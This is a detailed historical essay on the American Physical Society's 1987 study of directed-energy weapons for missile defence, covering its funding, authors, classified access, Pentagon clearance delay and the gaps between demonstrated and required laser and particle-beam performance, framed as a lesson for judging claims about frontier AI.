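# Technical reviews of contested weapons by professional societies: the American Physical Society's 1987 study of directed-energy weapons and its lessons for judging claims about frontier AI

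## Why did a physics society set out to judge a weapons programme?

In April 1987 the American Physical Society (APS), the largest organisation of professional physicists in the United States, published a technical study of directed-energy weapons. These weapons damage a target with a laser or a particle beam instead of a projectile, and the American government was funding research on them in the hope of shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles. The panel had access to classified data, and the Pentagon reviewed its text before publication. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, judged that most of the crucial components still had to improve by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). William Havens, the society's executive secretary, thought it might be the most important study the APS had ever done, according to *APS releases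 report on directed-energy weapons*, a news story in the magazine Physics Today.

Claims about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are similarly hard to check, because much of the evidence is held by the companies that build the models and outsiders have little access to it. The APS faced this problem when it studied a secret weapons programme, and overcame it at least in part.

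A professional society is a membership body for one discipline. The American Physical Society (APS), founded in 1899, draws its members from universities, industry and national laboratories. For most of its history it ran meetings and published journals. According to its *Reports & Studies*, it set out in 1973 to serve the public more directly, partly by making technical studies. A professional society review is a technical assessment that such a body commissions and publishes itself, independently of the technology's sponsors. The APS Council, the society's governing body, decides whether to release a review, with advice from the Panel on Public Affairs and a separate group of reviewers.

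The US government had other sources of advice on missile defence. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) describes two panels that the Pentagon set up, one under James Fletcher to plan the research and one under Fred Hoffman to study the consequences for nuclear policy. The department that appoints such a panel also sets its question, and Fletcher's was how to run a programme. The National Academy of Sciences, whose members elect one another, also produces reports, usually when a government agency requests and pays for them. A petition shows how many people hold a view but contains no calculations. An advocacy group's paper may contain many good ones, but everybody knows that the group picked its side before the work started.

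The society's independence had limits too. Federal agencies had paid for its earlier studies, and many of its members worked in laboratories that took Pentagon money.

### The programme and the flight of a missile

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked the American scientific community, which had given the country nuclear weapons, to find a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". In 1984 the Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) recounts. The programme was named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but most people called it Star Wars. By mid-1985 the administration was proposing to spend $26 billion on it over five years.

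The purpose of the spending remained unclear. Carter complained that nobody had said whether the goal was a perfect defence, a nearly perfect one or something more modest, so he had no technical standard for measuring progress. A shield over every American city is far harder to build than a defence that saves some missile silos from a first strike. Critics usually attacked the idea of such a shield, which SDI officials tended to say they had never promised.

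Carter illustrates the technical problem with a hypothetical Soviet missile that climbs like the American MX. In the boost phase, three rocket stages burn for a little under three minutes and carry it to about 200 km. The last stage then drops away, leaving a small vehicle, the "bus", which carries ten warheads. During the post-boost phase, which lasts about another eight minutes, the bus changes course slightly before releasing each warhead, and it also releases decoys. The warheads and decoys coast together through space in the midcourse phase. In the terminal phase, they fall back into the atmosphere a little over two minutes before impact, and the air slows the lighter decoys, which makes them distinguishable from the warheads.

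A defender would much rather shoot early, when each missile is a single target. Its booster is large, fragile and extremely hot, and a decoy would have to match all that heat. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* gives the Fletcher panel's reported estimate of what the defence would face minutes later, in an attack by 2,000 missiles: 10 to 100 or more objects from each missile. That is a total of 20,000 to 200,000 objects, possibly more, for the later layers of the defence to handle.

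Shooting early is difficult because the boost phase is very short and happens over enemy territory, out of sight of any American ground station. Beams looked attractive because they were fast. Light covers 3,000 km in a hundredth of a second, while an interceptor rocket flying at 10 km per second would need five minutes, and by then the MX-like booster would have burnt out. Beams might also have been useful in midcourse. In a talk summary that the Forum on Physics and Society (1986), a division of the APS, printed in its newsletter, Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden of SDIO proposed firing particle beams at the objects in space and identifying the real warheads by the radiation that came back.

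The attacker could respond by shortening the boost phase. Studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in under a minute, at 80 to 90 km, if it gave up a quarter of its payload. The air at that height still blocks some kinds of beam. Carter also pointed out that in earlier disputes over missile defence analysts had a definite system to analyse, whereas SDI consisted of "paper concepts". Even without a system to test, outside physicists could examine the physics on which all the concepts rested.

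### Physicists take sides

Many physicists had already made up their minds. In May 1985 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, bought a full page in the New York Times to declare the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, technically naive, militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and morally repugnant. About 1,000 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, had joined the group's opposition to SDI, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Robert Wilson of Bell Labs was one of the laureates, but his colleague Arno Penzias, who had shared the 1978 prize with him, refused to sign. "The only defensible position for a scientist is to await the data," Penzias said, adding that it would be dishonest to lend a scientist's credentials to a verdict on research one had not studied.

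Penzias had a point about the advertisement, which gave readers nothing to check. His advice is harder to apply generally, because Congress had to vote on funding every year whether or not the data were available, but it is a good argument for having someone collect the data.

The campaign grew, and by 13 May 1986 some 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged to do no SDI research, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University led a new pro-SDI committee of around 90 scientists, about half of them physicists. Signature counts show only who is willing to sign, so the Union of Concerned Scientists hired a polling firm, Peter D. Hart Research Associates, to interview 549 physicists picked at random from the APS directory.

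The survey's 549 respondents called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%. They opposed deployment by 62% to 23%, and by 83% to 11% they expected the Soviet Union to find effective countermeasures even to a defence that worked against existing weapons. But they favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%, and opposed testing by only 49% to 43%. An advocacy group paid for the survey, so the results need some caution, but the sample was random and the strong support for research did not help the sponsor's case. The margin of error is about four points either way, which is too small to change the main result, though the split on testing could be chance. In a separate poll by William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, members of the National Academy of Sciences opposed the programme by 461 to 20, but Shurcliff had opened the survey letter by calling SDI "doomed to failure",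 and only about a third of the members replied.

In a January 1985 CBS News/New York Times poll, 62% of Americans said a Star Wars system could work, and 23% said it could not. By contrast, two-thirds of the physicists in the Hart survey thought it improbable that SDI could protect the whole population. Someone needed to explain this difference with numbers that both groups could inspect.

Congress's own research office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), had already tried to judge the programme. It commissioned Carter's paper and Carter had full access to classified material. Carter concluded in April 1984 that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. The Pentagon formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the Heritage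 Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured SDI, accused the office of putting politics ahead of analysis and of letting secrets out. Some of this was guilt by association, since Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The procedural complaint was more solid. By Warner's account, OTA showed the draft informally to an Army official, who warned that it contained sensitive material, and then published it without formal clearance from anyone.

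OTA's full report of September 1985 was more guarded. Its advisory panel included Seitz, the former defence secretary Robert McNamara and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and a prominent critic of SDI, and its stated purpose was to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. Anthony Fainberg, who worked on the report, summarised its findings in the Forum on Physics and Society newsletter. It found that available or soon-available technology could protect a fraction of America's land-based missiles, that no defence could assure the survival of nearly all Americans if the Soviet Union was determined to destroy cities, and that nobody could yet tell how well an affordable system would perform. The physicists' study was meant to help answer roughly that last question, at least for beam weapons.

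A sceptic could suspect a physicist on the APS panel of hostility to the programme or of dependence on it. If the Hart survey was right, most APS members thought the whole programme a mistake. At the society's Washington meeting in April 1986, its director of public affairs, Robert Park, argued from the platform that SDI was bad for the economy. The SDIO speakers due to open that evening's session never appeared, and Worden explained that it had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". But physicists who wanted Pentagon funding had a reason not to criticise SDI. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* quotes Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief by then, telling senators of a reluctance to fund researchers who were outspoken against the department's aims, even for basic research.

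### The studies the society had already made

The APS had done such studies before. In 1974 and 1975 it ran three at the same time, on reactor safety, radiation damage to materials and the efficient use of energy. *A service to the nation*, an editorial in Physics Today, reports that some physicists doubted a learned society should do such work at all, and that the Council approved the studies only as "one-time experiments". The reports were well received, and more followed, on nuclear waste in 1977 and solar cells in 1979. But the historian Turnbull (2024) records that the energy study angered more radical physicists, who objected that it ignored industry and left consumers to save the energy.

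The reactor study set the pattern for the society's later ones. Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara chaired a group of twelve physicists, chemists and engineers for a year, and the eminent physicists Wolfgang Panofsky, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf reviewed the work for the Council. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, shared the cost with the National Science Foundation. The group studied only the technical safety of one type of reactor. It left out waste disposal, the rest of the fuel cycle, and whether the country needed nuclear power.

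The group's findings, reported in Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*, did not fully support either side. The group found no reason for substantial short-term concern, but it concluded that a major accident would probably harm more people than experts had supposed. It also had no confidence in the absolute accident probabilities in the government's draft risk study. Much of the argument was about extrapolation. The government planned to test emergency cooling on a 55-megawatt reactor and apply the lessons to 3,300-megawatt reactors, sixty times the size. Lewis's group was very sceptical that the results would scale. Judging a weapon from a laboratory laser involves the same problem, with an even larger difference in scale.

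In the summer of 1983, a few months after Reagan's speech, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the APS for another study. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the damaged reactor had leaked only about one ten-millionth of its radioactive iodine, and the industry hoped that regulators would assume smaller releases in every severe accident and relax their rules. Richard Wilson of Harvard led the group, which was chartered to examine the science behind the estimates. Levi's *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants* summarises its report of February 1985. The group expected lower releases in many accidents because containment buildings would last longer than analysts had thought, iodine and caesium would tend to form compounds that don't easily escape, and radioactive particles would settle on surfaces on their way out.

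The group refused to extend this to all accidents. A molten core eroding a concrete floor might drive off elements that normally stay in the melt, such as lanthanum. A release of 0.1% of the lanthanum would give a person five miles downwind the same dose as a release of 4% of the iodine. The chemistry was poorly understood, and computer models gave very different results, sometimes when different people ran the same code.

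Two other bodies had just reviewed essentially the same evidence. The American Nuclear Society, the nuclear field's own professional society, saw grounds for cutting the old estimates by more than a factor of ten, and in some cases by several factors of ten. An industry-funded programme also expected much lower releases and concluded that existing plants needed no major changes. Levi thought the APS report might have slowed the move to lower the official figures. The three groups had somewhat different charters, so the comparison is imperfect, but of the two professional societies, the one closer to the technology was more confident. Being a professional society evidently does not guarantee caution, and distance from the technology under review may matter more.

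### The Council's decision

The APS Council authorised a study of directed-energy weapons in November 1983, eight months after Reagan's speech. Bloembergen and Patel's group said the motive was a "divergence of views" among scientists after the speech. The newspaper advertisement, the pledges and the polls cannot explain the decision, because they came after the work had begun. The Council hoped that its panel would see classified information and that an unclassified report would be ready by the autumn of 1985. Unlike with its reactor studies, the society turned to private foundations for money.

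Encouragement came quickly from inside the Pentagon. On 12 December 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, wrote to Charles Hebel of Xerox, who was vice chairman of the society's Panel on Public Affairs and had served on the 1975 reactor study. In the letter, which Physics Today quotes, DeLauer endorsed an independent and impartial study by a prestigious professional body such as the APS, saying it "could be highly beneficial in coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims."

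Read plainly, that is an invitation to an impartial inquiry and a hope about its result. DeLauer may have meant only that the physicists should stop quarrelling and help, and he did not believe in the shield unconditionally. In May 1983 he had told the New York Times that any defence would have to come with an arms control agreement, because if the Soviet Union could keep adding missiles without limit, "no defensive system will work".

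## How was the study written with classified information?

After the Council's decision in November 1983, the society needed another year to assemble the authors, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Finding Aid to the Records of the American Physical Society* (2004), a catalogue of the project's papers. They first met in February 1985 at a New York hotel and thought they might publish in April 1986. The report came out a year after that date, and the government's security review took more than six months.

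### The charter and the money

To raise money, the society had to describe what its study group would examine. Bloembergen and colleagues reprinted that description alongside their summary. The group would study how to produce laser and particle beams at high intensity, what makes them spread or become unstable, how well they travel and focus over the thousands of kilometres to the targets of interest, and what they do to gases and solids. It would also ask whether engineers could build full-scale parts for a weapon, such as energy sources and aiming systems, and how far those parts might improve over the next decade.

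The society promised not to evaluate any particular weapon system in detail. But judging whether a laser is powerful enough requires some idea of what it must destroy, from how far away and how quickly. The group therefore planned to estimate how each component would perform against representative targets in a missile attack.

The X-ray laser, which was much discussed in the press, would draw its energy from a nuclear explosion. The society proposed to cover the laser's characteristics and effects. It excluded how the explosion would power the laser because this was, in its words, "an inherently classified subject".

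The finished report was narrower than the proposal. The society had led the foundations to expect order-of-magnitude cost estimates and a comparison with some projectile weapons. The group gave no costs, and it considered kinetic-energy weapons, interceptors that destroy a target by collision, only where they would support beams. George Pake of Xerox, who chaired a separate committee that reviewed the report, defended the lack of cost estimates in his letter to the Council, writing that nobody knew enough about the hardware to cost it accurately. He also noted that SDIO had changed its emphasis during the study. It now favoured kinetic-energy weapons in the short term and wanted beams mainly for telling warheads from decoys, whereas the group had written mostly about destroying targets. Any panel with a fixed charter risks such a mismatch when officials can change their plans before it finishes.

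The group also left out battle-management software, arms control and strategic stability. It did not judge how well SDIO was running its research either. Although the group had clearances, Pake thought it could not realistically have done so, because so much of the programme was secret and the activities were so varied. Leaving out arms control had a practical advantage, because supporters and opponents of missile defence can agree on how much power a laser needs without agreeing on whether anyone should build it.

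The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation gave $200,000 each for the study, and the American Physical Society paid the rest. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, had offered to seek support from federal agencies, but the study used no federal money.

### The authors and their reviewers

Private money kept the Pentagon from paying for the study, but many of the authors depended on the Pentagon in other ways. The study group had fifteen members. Nicolaas Bloembergen, one of its co-chairs, had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on laser spectroscopy. The other, Kumar Patel, had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Sorted by employer, the group looked like this:

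| Employer | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Bloembergen (Harvard), Hertzberg (Washington), Marshall (Columbia), Salpeter (Cornell), Sullivan (Illinois), Wyant (Arizona), Yariv (Caltech), Zare (Stanford) | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons laboratory | Clem and Miller (both Sandia) | 2 |
| Armed forces | Avizonis (Air Force Weapons Laboratory), Johnson (US Military Academy) | 2 |
| University-run defence laboratory | Morrow (MIT Lincoln Laboratory) | 1 |
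| Civilian national laboratory | Sessler (Lawrence Berkeley) | 1 |
| Industry | Patel (AT&T Bell Laboratories) | 1 |

Charles Hebel of Xerox, to whom the Pentagon's research chief had written in 1983, was executive officer, and Alex Glass of KMS Fusion was principal consultant. Reports disagree on the number of authors, mostly because some count these two and others don't. Press' *‘Star wars’ obstacles thought daunting* (1987), a New Zealand newspaper's summary of a New York Times story, gives 15, and the Los Angeles Times' *Physicists Cast Doubt on Feasibility of ‘Star Wars’* gives 17. An Albuquerque newspaper printed 16, perhaps by including Hebel but not Glass. The Harvard student newspaper printed 18, which doesn't match any way of counting the official list.

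By employer, a third of the members came from weapons laboratories, defence laboratories or the military, and just over half came from universities. This count understates the group's ties to the programme, because university physicists also consult. CHSTM's *Benjamin Wilson (Harvard University)* (2018), the abstract of a historian's talk posted by the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, reports that most of the group worked for organisations funded by SDI, as employees or consultants. In the early 1960s, Bloembergen and Charles Townes had been among a few physicists who advised the Institute for Defense Analyses on whether lasers could shoot down missiles. Their work on how intense light interacts with matter helped to start nonlinear optics and later helped Bloembergen win his Nobel Prize.

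The programme's defenders suspected the opposite bias. In May 1987 Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told Republican members of Congress that some of the study's authors and reviewers opposed SDI or had "expressed deep reservations in private". Physics Today (1987) reports that Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, whose technical critique Wood was presenting, rejected this charge. "There was no cabal," Canavan said. "The fault is not in the panel's politics but in its math." Val Fitch, who as the society's president had reason to defend the report, called it "as objective as humanly possible".

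Wood was probably right that some members had doubts, since a poll the year before had found most APS members opposed to the programme. But a physicist can take SDI money and still doubt that SDI will work, so the two suspicions do not cancel out, and neither is much evidence about the calculations. A panel without any defence scientists would have been easy to dismiss as ignorant of the field, and some of the defence scientists on this one were fairly well disposed to the programme. Petras Avizonis, technical director for lasers and optics at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, is named on the report alongside the university physicists. He said after its release that he had found "no basic science that said you cannot do it", and that the country should build the system if it proved effective.

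A separate review committee of six examined the work for the Council. Its members were Pake, then Xerox's vice president for research; Michael May of Livermore; Wolfgang Panofsky of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center; Arthur Schawlow of Stanford; and Townes and Herbert York of the University of California. They were eminent and knew the subject, but some had ties to the authors. Schawlow had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize with Bloembergen, Townes had advised on laser weapons with Bloembergen in the 1960s, and Pake came from the same company as the study group's executive officer. A journal editor looking for independent referees might have hesitated over half of the committee. Few people worked in laser physics at that level, but the society could have looked to neighbouring fields for one or two more reviewers.

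### Access in return for review

Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of SDIO, agreed to let the group see classified material. *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, Yoo's story in the Harvard Crimson, says the physicists agreed in return to submit their text to the Department of Defense before publishing it. By June 1985 both Abrahamson and Keyworth had assured the group of their cooperation.

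The APS Council wanted an unclassified report, so the group had to study classified information and then leave it out of the text. The government could check the draft for secrets but had no right to edit the group's opinions. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the office that decided what was secret also ran the programme the group was judging. The physicists avoided the accusation of leaking that Carter's paper had drawn in 1984, but only by giving the Pentagon the power to delay the report.

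Accounts of what the group saw differ slightly. Yoo describes "unprecedented access to classified documents", but the society's press release, included in SDIO's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a collection of papers about the study, mentions only "classified technical briefings". The difference matters because the briefer chooses what goes into a briefing. Physics Today also reports extensive help from government agencies, national laboratories and contractors, and at least five of the authors worked in places where they could have learned a good deal without being briefed.

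The group dealt with the X-ray laser through a subcommittee, presumably because data on nuclear explosives require a separate clearance that not every member held. The society had told its funders that it would not evaluate the nuclear side of the device. In its brief published findings, the subcommittee said that an X-ray laser driven by a nuclear explosion had been demonstrated, that many of the physical concepts still needed validation, and that nobody had proved a militarily useful version was possible. Judging by the table of contents, the supporting section fills about two pages, while each of the other three main types of laser gets ten or more. It cites public work, including an article in Nature and a Livermore official's remarks in Science. Readers therefore had to take most of what the group said about this weapon on trust.

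### Six and a half months of clearance

In June 1986 the study group finished a draft and gave it to Pake's committee, which asked for something closer to a finished product before the Pentagon saw it. On 25 September 1986 the group sent Abrahamson more than 800 double-spaced pages with over 100 figures and tables. The authors believed that the text contained nothing secret. (The society's press release puts this submission on 25 September 1987, five months after the report came out. It is plainly a slip for 1986.)

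In December SDIO told the group that it considered roughly half of the report classified. The authors probably hadn't been careless, since several of them handled secret material in their jobs. Part of the problem was that published facts can still be officially secret. For example, SDIO altered a power figure for chemical lasers during the review, and allowed the correct one only after the magazine Aviation Week had printed it.

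Just before Christmas the group and SDIO officials went through the report paragraph by paragraph and marked the disputed items. Each member of the group then took sections to rewrite. In many cases they replaced the disputed material with their own calculation or a reference to the open literature, reasoning that a number anyone can derive or look up reveals no secrets. At least one reference may have been added during this rewriting. The group cites a magazine article dated November 1986 for its judgement that the X-ray laser's potential was uncertain. It had submitted its text in September, so it must have added the citation afterwards.

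The rewriting took time, but it probably made the report better. Readers can check a calculation, whereas they have to take a figure from a secret briefing on trust. Within a month of publication, Canavan and Wood put the report's numbers into its own formulas and said, rightly or wrongly, that they got different answers from the report's.

The revised text went back to SDIO in January 1987. At the end of the month Louis Marquet, an SDIO official, told a physics meeting in San Francisco that the report would probably come out within a couple of weeks. Instead, lawyers and classification officials at SDIO, the State Department, the Department of Energy and the three military services spent at least a month reading it. It also went to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where the readers included the public information office, whose staff had no obvious role in finding secrets but would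 want to know what the report said before it came out.

On 21 March SDIO sent Patel a version of the report with passages removed. He and his colleagues rejected it because both the study group and the review committee thought the missing passages were crucial to the report's integrity. They needed permission to print the passages, but they could refuse to put their names to the report without them, and a public refusal by a panel of this standing would have embarrassed the Pentagon. Patel negotiated with SDIO and the Office of the Secretary of Defense and recovered some of the deleted material. SDIO's directed-energy office cleared the report on 10 April, after asking him for a few last changes and deletions. The whole process had taken 197 days.

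### The charge of political delay

In the next day's Harvard Crimson, several members of the study group anonymously accused Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's office of holding the report back for political reasons. To explain the motive, one member said, "Congress is hacking away at the SDI budget this very minute." The members said that the Pentagon's own security experts had cleared the text, and that a week later Weinberger's office had declared parts of it "problematic and unpublishable". They added that Abrahamson had written to that office strongly urging release.

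Major David Rigby, a spokesman for SDI, said there was "no truth" to the idea that anyone was holding the report for political reasons. He promised that it would appear in the foreseeable future but would not say who was reviewing it. Weinberger's spokesmen declined to comment, Patel did not return Yoo's calls, and Bloembergen was in Germany. The members had made their charge on 10 April, the day the clearance came through, so they may have spoken before they heard about it.

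Their account of where the report was stuck is believable, because the negotiations of late March and early April involved Weinberger's office as well as SDIO. Another member of the group told Physics Today that some SDIO staff had had to "push the bureaucracy pretty hard" to get the report out, which is consistent with the story of Abrahamson's letter. If so, SDIO, which ran the programme, helped get criticism of its own technology published, and the obstruction came from higher up.

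The motive is harder to establish. The same member of the group offered a more ordinary explanation for much of the delay: "After all, who wants to read an 800-page report?" Reviews by several agencies, one after another, could easily have taken up February and March without any instructions from Weinberger. If he did mean to keep the report out of the budget debate, he failed. It came out in April, and in June both houses of Congress were still set on cutting some $2 billion or more from SDI's request. The accusers were anonymous and were guessing at the intentions of people in another office. Weinberger's office probably did slow the report down, but nobody has shown why. The society's letters from January to June 1987 survive in the American Institute of Physics archive and may contain better evidence.

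After the report was cleared, typesetters on Long Island rushed to print it while Pake's committee and the Council read photocopies. Pake sent his letter of recommendation on 20 April, the Council adopted the report on the 21st, and the society released it on the 23rd, during its spring meeting near Washington. The Council had at most eleven days with the final text, which still ran to more than 800 typed pages. It must have relied heavily on Pake's committee, which had been familiar with the draft since June.

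People gave different figures for how long the study took, depending on where they started and stopped counting. The society called it an 18-month study in its press release, which roughly fits the period between the first meeting and the submission to SDIO. Patel told physicists at the spring meeting that it had taken 21 months from start to release, although 26 months had passed since that weekend in New York and 41 since the Council's decision. Page counts also differ slightly, as the society advertised a preprint of 423 pages, while Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), a printed debate between the critic and the two co-chairs, gives 424.

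### What access bought

Pake wrote at the end of his letter that, because the group had seen classified information, it knew that its basic conclusions "will not be invalidated by any existing information not available to the public". This was the main benefit of access. Officials can always answer an outside critic of a secret programme by hinting that the critic would think differently if he knew what they knew, and Pake's statement made that answer much harder to give. Carter could have said something similar in 1984, but he was writing alone for a congressional office, while Pake spoke for a group that included people from Sandia and the Air Force's own laser laboratory.

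Readers could not verify the assurance, but many people with clearances could have contradicted it. SDIO's directed-energy office had good reason to do so if the group had overlooked a secret breakthrough. In May 1987 the office complained at length about the group's conclusions, but it also wrote that the study had identified "basically no new issues". The office meant this as reassurance about the programme, and the remark also suggests that the physicists and the programme's managers were working from much the same list of problems, as one would hope if the physicists had real access to classified information.

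Pake described the deletions as small but significant, affecting a "minuscule" fraction of the material. By his account, the only serious loss was that the authors could not discuss in detail some of the countermeasures open to the attacker, and these were a very small share of the countermeasures they covered. He was describing the final text, after Patel had won back part of what SDIO cut in March. The government had a legitimate interest in the cuts, since a detailed list of ways to defeat an American defence would have been useful to Moscow. But removing ways to beat a defence also makes it look easier to build, so on this point the published version was, if anything, more favourable to SDI than the one the authors had written.

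Readers also had to trust the group's judgement about what to leave out. Wood and Canavan told the Republican congressmen that someone had "authoritatively informed" the study group that a five-megawatt laser with a four-metre mirror could destroy all current Soviet missiles at a high rate. They were puzzled that the report did not mention this. The group may have disbelieved the claim, or thought it irrelevant because the Soviet Union would have tougher missiles by the time anyone deployed such a laser. Readers without a clearance could not tell why the claim was left out, or even confirm that the briefing had taken place.

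Pake's assurance covered only "existing" information, and it lost some of its value during the clearance process. When the report was released, SDIO objected that it was a "snapshot-in-time" from the period when the group was preparing it, and that some technologies had since improved by several orders of magnitude. The government's own review took up more than six months of that interval.

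## What did the study find, and how do its numbers work?

Bloembergen and colleagues concluded that nobody had enough information to say whether engineers could make beam weapons perform well enough for missile defence. They estimated that finding out would take "a decade or more of intensive research" even in the best of circumstances. The country would then know enough to make an informed decision about whether the weapons could do the job and survive an attack, but would still have to develop and build them.

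Patel likewise told reporters on the morning of the release that the group had not judged whether the system would work, "because we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means." SDIO had not settled on a design or a goal. The group could still compare each technology with the job it would have to do, and it presented the results in 26 numbered conclusions. Six are about the beam devices, eight about mirrors and the atmosphere, five about finding and tracking targets, two about electrical power, and five about survival and countermeasures.

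### Working back from the target

The group estimated how much energy would wreck a missile's booster, how well the beam would travel through air or space, and how far away the weapon would be. Together these determine how bright the beam must be, according to a passage from the first chapter that Physics Today printed. The group then stated how far the best demonstrated performance fell short of what was needed.

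The size of the shortfall depends on the mission. The group chose a demanding one, in which beams protect the whole country by destroying a large share of the missiles during the boost phase. It acknowledged that smaller missions, such as picking out warheads to defend missile silos, would need less capable beams.

Brightness is the power of a beam divided by the solid angle into which it spreads, measured in watts per steradian (W/sr). For a nearly perfect laser beam it is roughly

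B = P × A / λ²

where P is the laser's power, A is the area of the last mirror and λ is the wavelength of the light. All light spreads after it leaves a mirror, and it spreads more if the wavelength is long or the mirror is small. Dividing the brightness by the square of the distance gives the intensity at the target.

Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, refer to a 20-megawatt chemical laser with a mirror 10 m across and a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres (millionths of a metre). The mirror has an area of about 79 square metres. Multiplying that area by 20 million watts and dividing by the wavelength squared gives a brightness of about 2 × 10²⁰ watts per steradian. At a range of 2,000 km, or 2 million metres, the intensity is about 50 million watts per square metre, or 5 kilowatts per square centimetre, in a spot around 70 cm wide.

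The time a beam needs to damage a booster depends on the booster's skin. When it set its power requirements, the group assumed that the Soviet Union would add a nominal 1 gram of shielding per square centimetre, as a coating that burns away and carries the heat with it. Burning off a gram of such material takes very roughly 10 kilojoules, so the beam would need about 2 seconds, and an unshielded booster would fail sooner.

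In one calculation, Canavan assumed that the defence had 100 seconds to destroy 1,000 missiles. At 2 seconds per missile, this would take 2,000 seconds of beam time, so 20 lasers would have to be in range and firing continuously, with no time lost changing targets. Most of the satellites would be elsewhere in the world when the attack came. Canavan assumed that about 10 mirrors would be in range from a fleet of 50 to 100. At that ratio, a defence with 20 in range would need 100 to 200 satellites.

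The laser's intensity at the target falls with the square of both range and wavelength. At 1,000 km the same laser would be four times as intense and would need only half a second per missile. The group used 2,000 km because its briefers mentioned that figure most often, and it corresponds to satellites about 1,000 km up. Canavan favoured lower orbits, which allow weaker lasers but require more satellites and leave them more exposed to attack. A visible-light laser at 0.5 micrometres with the same power and mirror would be 29 times as bright. With only 4 MW and a 4 m mirror, it would roughly match the chemical laser. People in the field therefore preferred short-wavelength lasers, even though these were further from the power they needed.

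### The devices and their gaps

A chemical laser burns fluorine with hydrogen, or with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, to make vibrating molecules that give up their energy as infrared light. In an iodine laser, a chemical reaction produces energised oxygen, which passes its energy to iodine atoms. An excimer laser uses electrons to excite a gas and form molecules, such as krypton fluoride, that hold together only while excited and emit ultraviolet light as they fall apart. A free-electron laser uses a fast beam of electrons instead of a gas. A magnetic field makes the electrons wiggle and radiate.

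A neutral particle beam consists of fast hydrogen atoms. The machine accelerates hydrogen ions that carry an extra electron, since electric fields can push only charged particles. It then strips off the extra electron so that the Earth's magnetic field cannot bend the beam. An electron beam stays charged, and it would spread and bend unless a laser first made a channel of ionised gas to guide it. At very high altitudes there is too little gas to form the channel, and lower down the beam becomes unstable. Particle beams deposit their energy inside the target, whereas lasers heat or strike its surface.

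The table compares what existed with what the group thought each device would need, mostly for destroying boosters. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. MeV stands for million electronvolts, a measure of each particle's energy.

| Device | Required | Demonstrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | About 20 MW | More than 1 MW (preprint: more than 200 kW) | Factor of 20 (preprint: at least 100) |
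| Iodine laser | About 500 MW or more, inferred from the gap | 5 kW | At least 100,000 |
| Excimer laser | At least 100 megajoules per pulse or burst, ideally ten times a second | About 10 kilojoules in one pulse | At least 10,000 |
| Free-electron laser | Average of at least 1 GW near 1 micrometre, with peaks of 0.1 to 1 TW | Peaks of about 1 MW at 1 micrometre | 100,000 to 1 million in peak power, by division |
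| Neutral particle beam | More than 100 milliamperes at a few hundred MeV, for about 10 seconds | Several hundred MeV, but at about a hundredth of the current | For machines at full current, 100 in voltage and 100 in the share of time they can run |
| Electron beam | Several hundred MeV in microsecond pulses, more than ten a second, over 1,000 km | Tens of MeV in shorter pulses, a few a second; guiding over 95 m | At least 10 in voltage, 100 in pulse length and 1,000 in average power; several orders of magnitude in distance |

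The journal version of July 1987 changed only the chemical-laser gap in this table, from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. Bloembergen and Patel described the other changes as minor rewording. The required power stayed at 20 MW, which is both 100 times 200 kW and 20 times 1 MW. The preprint's lower figure of 200 kW was left over from the security review. An editor's note in The Scientist's *APS*, which printed excerpts in 1987, gave the range of gaps as factors of 100 to 1 million or more, but after the correction the range should start at 20.

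Even the factor of 20 is a bit misleading, because brightness also depends on wavelength and mirror size. The best performer was the Navy's MIRACL laser, and Laser Focus World's *Pulsed electric-discharge DF laser produces 4.95 J pulses* (2013) gives its output as up to 2.2 MW for about a minute. By that figure, the 20 MW laser in the example was only about nine times as powerful. But MIRACL's wavelength was 3.8 micrometres, which halves the brightness compared with 2.7, and nobody had a 10 m mirror in space. The Hubble Space Telescope, then still awaiting launch, had a 2.4 m mirror. With a mirror that size, MIRACL would have been about 1/300 as bright as the laser in the example. The co-chairs added that MIRACL's design could not scale to much higher powers, so engineers would need a different kind of chemical laser, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

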